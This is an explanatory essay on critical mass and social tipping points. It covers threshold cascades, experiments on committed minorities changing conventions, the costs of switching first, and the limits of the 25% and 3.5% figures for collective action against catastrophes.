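How far a small group can get alone also depends on whether early or later efforts achieve the most. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985), in *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I*, compare two neighbourhoods that want the city to fill a pothole. In a middle-class area, the first phone call gives a 40% chance of a repair, the second raises it to 70% and the sixth to 90%. Two or three callers can do most of what is needed while everyone else does nothing. In a poor area with little political influence, 20 calls give a 1% chance, 40 give 10% and 60 give 90%. The first 40 callers add an average of only a quarter of a percentage point each, but they make it worthwhile for the next 20 to call, because each of those adds an average of four points.

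A critical mass, in this theory, is the small part of a group that makes large contributions while most members do little or nothing. In the middle-class area, it provides the benefit for everybody else. In the poor area, it provides what is needed to start, and other people then join in. The American civil rights movement followed both patterns. The legal staff of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and a few willing complainants won the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools, but the Montgomery bus boycott needed large numbers of people. Y2K partly fit the second pattern, since the organisations that started early paid for tools that made repairs cheap for the rest.

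Neither pattern guarantees that anyone will begin. Where the first efforts achieve the most, keen people have a reason to hold back. If they go first, they use up the easy gains, and less interested people will no longer think it worth adding anything. If the less interested go first, the keen may still find the remaining work worthwhile. Where the first efforts achieve almost nothing, people have even less apparent reason to start. Centola (2013) treats explaining where the critical mass comes from as the main problem for the theory.

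Marwell and Oliver argue that some people act when others don't because they have much more at stake or much more to give. Suppose a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes will lose its school unless somebody pays a lawyer $100,000. An owner who would lose $20,000 from the closure won't pay the whole bill, but a developer with 50 unsold houses there would lose $1 million and so would gain by paying it alone. This explanation works less well for a catastrophe that threatens everyone's life, because hardly anybody has fifty times as much to lose as their neighbours. In that case, the first to act are more likely to be governments, which act for many people at once, and people who care unusually strongly about others.

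### How a cascade works

The sociologist Mark Granovetter set out a simple way to study how a few people can bring in many others in 1978. Each person joins an activity once enough others have joined, and people differ in how many they need to see. Call that number a household's joining point, to keep it separate from the 60 households that the levee needs. Suppose the village has

- 10 households that will dig whatever anyone else does,
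- 20 that will join once 10 are digging,
- 30 that will join once 25 are digging, and
- 40 that will join once 60 are digging.

The first ten households start digging, and 20 more join them. Those 30 are enough to bring out the next 30, and the sight of 60 households digging brings out the last 40. All hundred households end up on the levee, although only ten were committed.

If one of those ten households stays in bed, only nine dig, nobody else reaches their joining point, and the village floods. That one household's choice has reduced the number of diggers from 100 to 9. A visitor might conclude that people in this village don't care about floods, even though 90 of the households that stayed home would have helped if enough others had.

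Extra commitment doesn't always restart a stalled cascade. If the group of 30 wanted to see 35 households digging before it joined, participation would stall at 30 households, and one more volunteer from the remaining 40 would raise the total only to 31.

### The 25% experiment

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a committed minority could overturn an established habit. The researchers recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, they paired group members at random, showed both partners a photograph of the same face, and asked each to type a name for it. Each partner gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. People saw only their own partner's answer, but every group soon settled on one name. Planted participants then began entering the same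 alternative name in every round.

The researchers tried minorities of roughly 15% to 35%. In the five groups where the planted participants made up less than 25%, they failed, and by the end an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name. The largest minority that failed was 21%. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, at least 72% of the others switched. In one case, a group that switched had just one more planted participant than a matching group that didn't.

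The result depends on how people use their memories. In the researchers' model, each person remembers the last twelve names they heard and uses the commonest, a rule that correctly predicted about 80% of the participants' choices. Wyse, Foxall and Tyson (2025), in *Tipping to Climate Action*, give a compact version of the mathematics. Let *c* be the committed share of the group and *r* the share of the time that people hear the new name. Let *S*(*r*) be the chance that the new name makes up most of a person's last twelve, with a tie counting as half. The share who use the new name then becomes

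*c* + (1 − *c*)*S*(*r*).

If a quarter of the group is committed, the others hear the new name 25% of the time at first. Only about 3% of them switch, but that raises the share using it to about 28%, which makes others more likely to switch, until everyone uses the new name. With a fifth of the group committed, the share using the new name settles at about 21%. With 24% committed, it settles at about 30%, so one more percentage point is enough to make everyone switch.

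Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal tipping point, and they show in simulations that it depends on the assumptions. If people remember their last 100 interactions, the minority has to be about 40%. If they remember only four, it can be much smaller, though still over 10%. The size of the population hardly matters above 1,000 people, but in a group of 20 each person is 5% of the total, so the minority can't be between 20% and 25%. The experiment also assumed that nobody preferred one name to the other. If people gain twice as much from matching on the new name, a minority of less than 10% can succeed.

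*Social tipping points are probably overrated* (Özden, 2024) criticises many journalists and climate activists for applying Centola's 25% result to large-scale social change, encouraged by headlines from Centola and his university such as "Tipping point for large-scale social change? Just 25 percent". Özden points out that few people care what a stranger in a photograph is called, while eating meat and flying on holiday are part of how they live. People also pick up most habits from family, groups of friends and the media rather than from a series of one-to-one meetings. The players in the experiment earned money by matching names, whereas someone who buys an electric car often pays extra. Even for a change as minor as using a reusable cup, Özden cites research that puts the tipping point at 50–65%.

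The objection about money seems too strong for some habits, because people do gain from using the same words or technical standards as everyone else. But it holds for most protective work, since a household that digs gives up several days no matter how many of its neighbours dig too.

### The cost of going first

A later experiment penalised people for switching before others did. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, divided 1,020 students into 54 small societies, most with 20 members. In every round, the members met in random pairs and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more by choosing blue, so blue became the norm. Then, one after another, players began to earn more by choosing green, until the whole society would have been better off switching. But players whose partner chose the other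 colour paid a penalty, which was larger when more of the society was choosing that other colour, so the first people to switch to green paid the most.

Let *b* be what a player gains by choosing the colour they prefer, and *p* the largest penalty. The tipping point is the share of people who must have switched before it pays for the others to follow, even if they don't expect to influence anyone:

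0.5 − 0.5(*b*/*p*).

Some players will switch earlier because they think they can speed up the change. A player who expects to bring it forward by *g* rounds has a joining point of

0.5 − 0.5(1 + *g*)(*b*/*p*).

If *b* is 14% of *p*, the tipping point is 43%, and a player would go first only if they expected this to bring the change forward by more than six rounds. If *b* is 40% of *p*, the tipping point is 30%, and one and a half rounds would be enough. Allowing for differences between people, the researchers predicted that societies would switch if the tipping point was below about 35% and otherwise stay with blue.

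| How the penalty or benefit was set | Tipping point | Societies that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Small benefit, large penalty | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players chose the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |

In 23 of these 24 cases, the model correctly predicted whether the society would switch. The most discouraging results came from the societies that chose their own penalties. Their members could have kept change cheap by setting low penalties, but they raised them over time, especially after paying large ones themselves. Andreoni and colleagues think the members were trying to avoid the cost of the transition, although everyone would have earned more after it. Most of the people who led a change would have earned more if everyone had stuck with blue throughout.

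The researchers also tried to help societies with a tipping point of 43% switch colours. A poll of members' preferred colours led five out of six societies to switch. Telling players what people in other societies preferred worked in four out of six. Rewarding those who led the change worked in only three out of six, apparently because it encouraged the leaders but not the slightly more cautious people who had to follow. Quickly showing everyone what others were choosing worked in one out of six and led to fewer attempts to switch, probably because would-be leaders could see that nearly everyone was still choosing blue.

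The payoffs were the same in the societies that held a poll as in the six that never switched. So despite the 96% accuracy, someone predicting whether a change will happen would need to know what people expect one another to do, as well as the costs and benefits of the change.

### When a push has little effect or backfires

In both experiments, people gained by matching the majority. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (Berger, Efferson and Vogt, 2021) considers actions that benefit everyone but burden the person who takes them. It gives three examples with invented numbers. Switching off the lights in a public bathroom takes almost no effort, so perhaps 10% of people doing it would be enough to bring in the rest. Taking bottles to a recycling point is more trouble, and its tipping point might be 50%. Giving up flights is a real sacrifice and might need 90%. The minority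 would then have to win over nearly everyone one by one, and the cascade would bring in only the last tenth.

There may also be no tipping point, because enough people will refuse no matter what others do. Or a habit may spread within one political party but not beyond it. Many contributions to preventing a catastrophe are more like giving up flights than switching off a light. Changing career to work on pandemic prevention doesn't get much easier when other people do it too. Supporting a law that funds the work takes far less sacrifice, and a minority would probably find that support easier to spread.

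Publicising how many people already help is a common way to encourage others, but it can reduce the number who help. Suppose 30 households are digging, and 15 of them are there only because they wrongly believe that at least 40 are. Another eight are at home but would join if they knew there were 30. If the true number is announced, 15 households stop and eight join, which leaves 23. Some of those may also stop when they see fewer people digging. Berger and colleagues describe two cafeterias that told customers what share of their coffee was sold in reusable mugs. The share rose at the cafeteria where it was already fairly high and fell at the one where it was low.

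However, people often underestimate how much their neighbours care. A commenter on Özden's essay describes a study in Saudi Arabia by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn. In the study, learning what other men thought about women working outside the home made men 9 percentage points more likely to accept help finding jobs for their wives. Accurate information about support therefore helps when people have underestimated it, though it can hurt when support is lower than they thought.

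### Whether the majority changes in time

The figure of about 25% recurs in newer research. Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025), in *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, reviewed the literature and found average tipping points of 24% in models and 27% in empirical studies, within a range of 10% to 43%. But their quantitative analysis counted only cases in which a minority's behaviour became the majority's, so nobody can work out from its averages how often a minority of 25% succeeds.

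Other models give much lower figures if the minority has plenty of time. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated people who copy what most of their neighbours have recently done. A minority that stayed in one place had to be about 25% of the population. If its members moved around even a little and kept meeting new people, a minority about a tenth that size could be enough. In many versions of the model, the minority always won eventually, and its size mainly affected how long this took. Doubling it cut the time by almost two-thirds. The simulated people had no preferences and gave up nothing by switching, so real minorities will usually find it harder.

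A committed minority may win over the majority too late to avert a danger with a deadline. Wyse and colleagues simulated a population in which 10% of people are committed to climate action at the start. Each bout of extreme weather temporarily adds 1.4 percentage points to that minority, and everyone else follows if it passes about 31%. The minority passed that threshold before 2100 in roughly 40% of 10,000 simulations, but mostly so late that temperatures in 2100 were similar to those in simulations where it never did. The 40% isn't a forecast, because the researchers chose their settings to make this happen about half the time. The finding about timing is more useful, but it may be too optimistic, because emissions in the model fall as soon as opinion changes, whereas a real country would still have to replace its power stations.

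If a cascade in the village begins only the day before the flood, all hundred households could turn out and still not finish the levee. Someone who joins a small minority early may help by starting the cascade sooner, even if the minority would have won without them.

### The 3.5% rule

Activists often quote a much smaller number than 25%, based on the "3.5% rule", which holds that no government has withstood a campaign that brought out 3.5% of its population at its peak. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth, whose research is the source of the rule, qualifies it in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2024). Bahrain's nonviolent movement of 2011–2014 appears to have failed decisively although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak, and most successful mass nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%. Large turnouts are associated with success,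 but organisation, momentum and leadership probably matter about as much, and often precede large turnouts. A movement that gathers 3.5% without building wider support may therefore match the turnout of successful movements but lack what made them succeed.

The 3.5% figure is a poor guide to preventing catastrophes. A crowd can threaten a government because the government depends on soldiers, officials and workers who can stop obeying it. Viruses and floods don't depend on anyone's obedience, so the number of people needed to stop them depends on the physical work involved. In the village, 3.5% is three or four households, which might be enough to put pressure on the mayor but can't do the work of 60. For the asteroid search, 3.5% of the world's population would have been about 240 million people in 2011, far more than the astronomers needed.

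The rule also measures attendance on one day, while many protective tasks take years. And it applies to one country at a time. If safety requires every country to control a dangerous kind of research, a successful campaign in one leaves the others free to continue.

The history of protest is more relevant when the main obstacle is a government that refuses to act. Even then, persuading a government to adopt a policy is a different task from removing its leaders, and the policy still has to work.

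### What bystanders do to a minority's chances

Someone who takes no part in an asteroid search doesn't slow it down. The astronomers can succeed while almost everyone else ignores them, and a bystander who expects them to succeed may well be right.

The people who resisted change in the naming experiment were more than bystanders. Everyone had to name the face in every round, and by still using the old name, they helped to keep it in place. Similarly, a household that stays at home can keep its neighbours below their joining points. An abstainer therefore often makes it a little harder for a minority to change what most people do.

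One more committed person decides the outcome only when the minority is close to its tipping point. In a group of 24 people with a tipping point of 25%, five committed people are too few and six are enough. An outsider seldom knows how close a real minority is, because the tipping point depends on other people's memories, expectations and what they stand to lose. As with the chance of being the sixtieth digger, a small chance of deciding the outcome can matter a great deal when a catastrophe is at stake.

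Committed minorities can also push a group in a dangerous direction. The planted participants in the naming experiment won by repeating a name that was no better than the one it replaced. Centola and colleagues mention research on China's "50 Cent Party", people whom the government has encouraged to join online discussions anonymously and steer the conversation away from public grievances. Simulations that Berger and colleagues cite suggest that a minority can wear down a helpful norm as well as establish one. AI systems may be open to similar influence, since Shymanski and colleagues report that Ashery and colleagues (2025) found similar tipping in groups of language models.

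A persistent group that insists the levee is sound could therefore lead people to stop digging, just as a persistent group of diggers could lead others to join in. People who wait to see what others do may follow either group.
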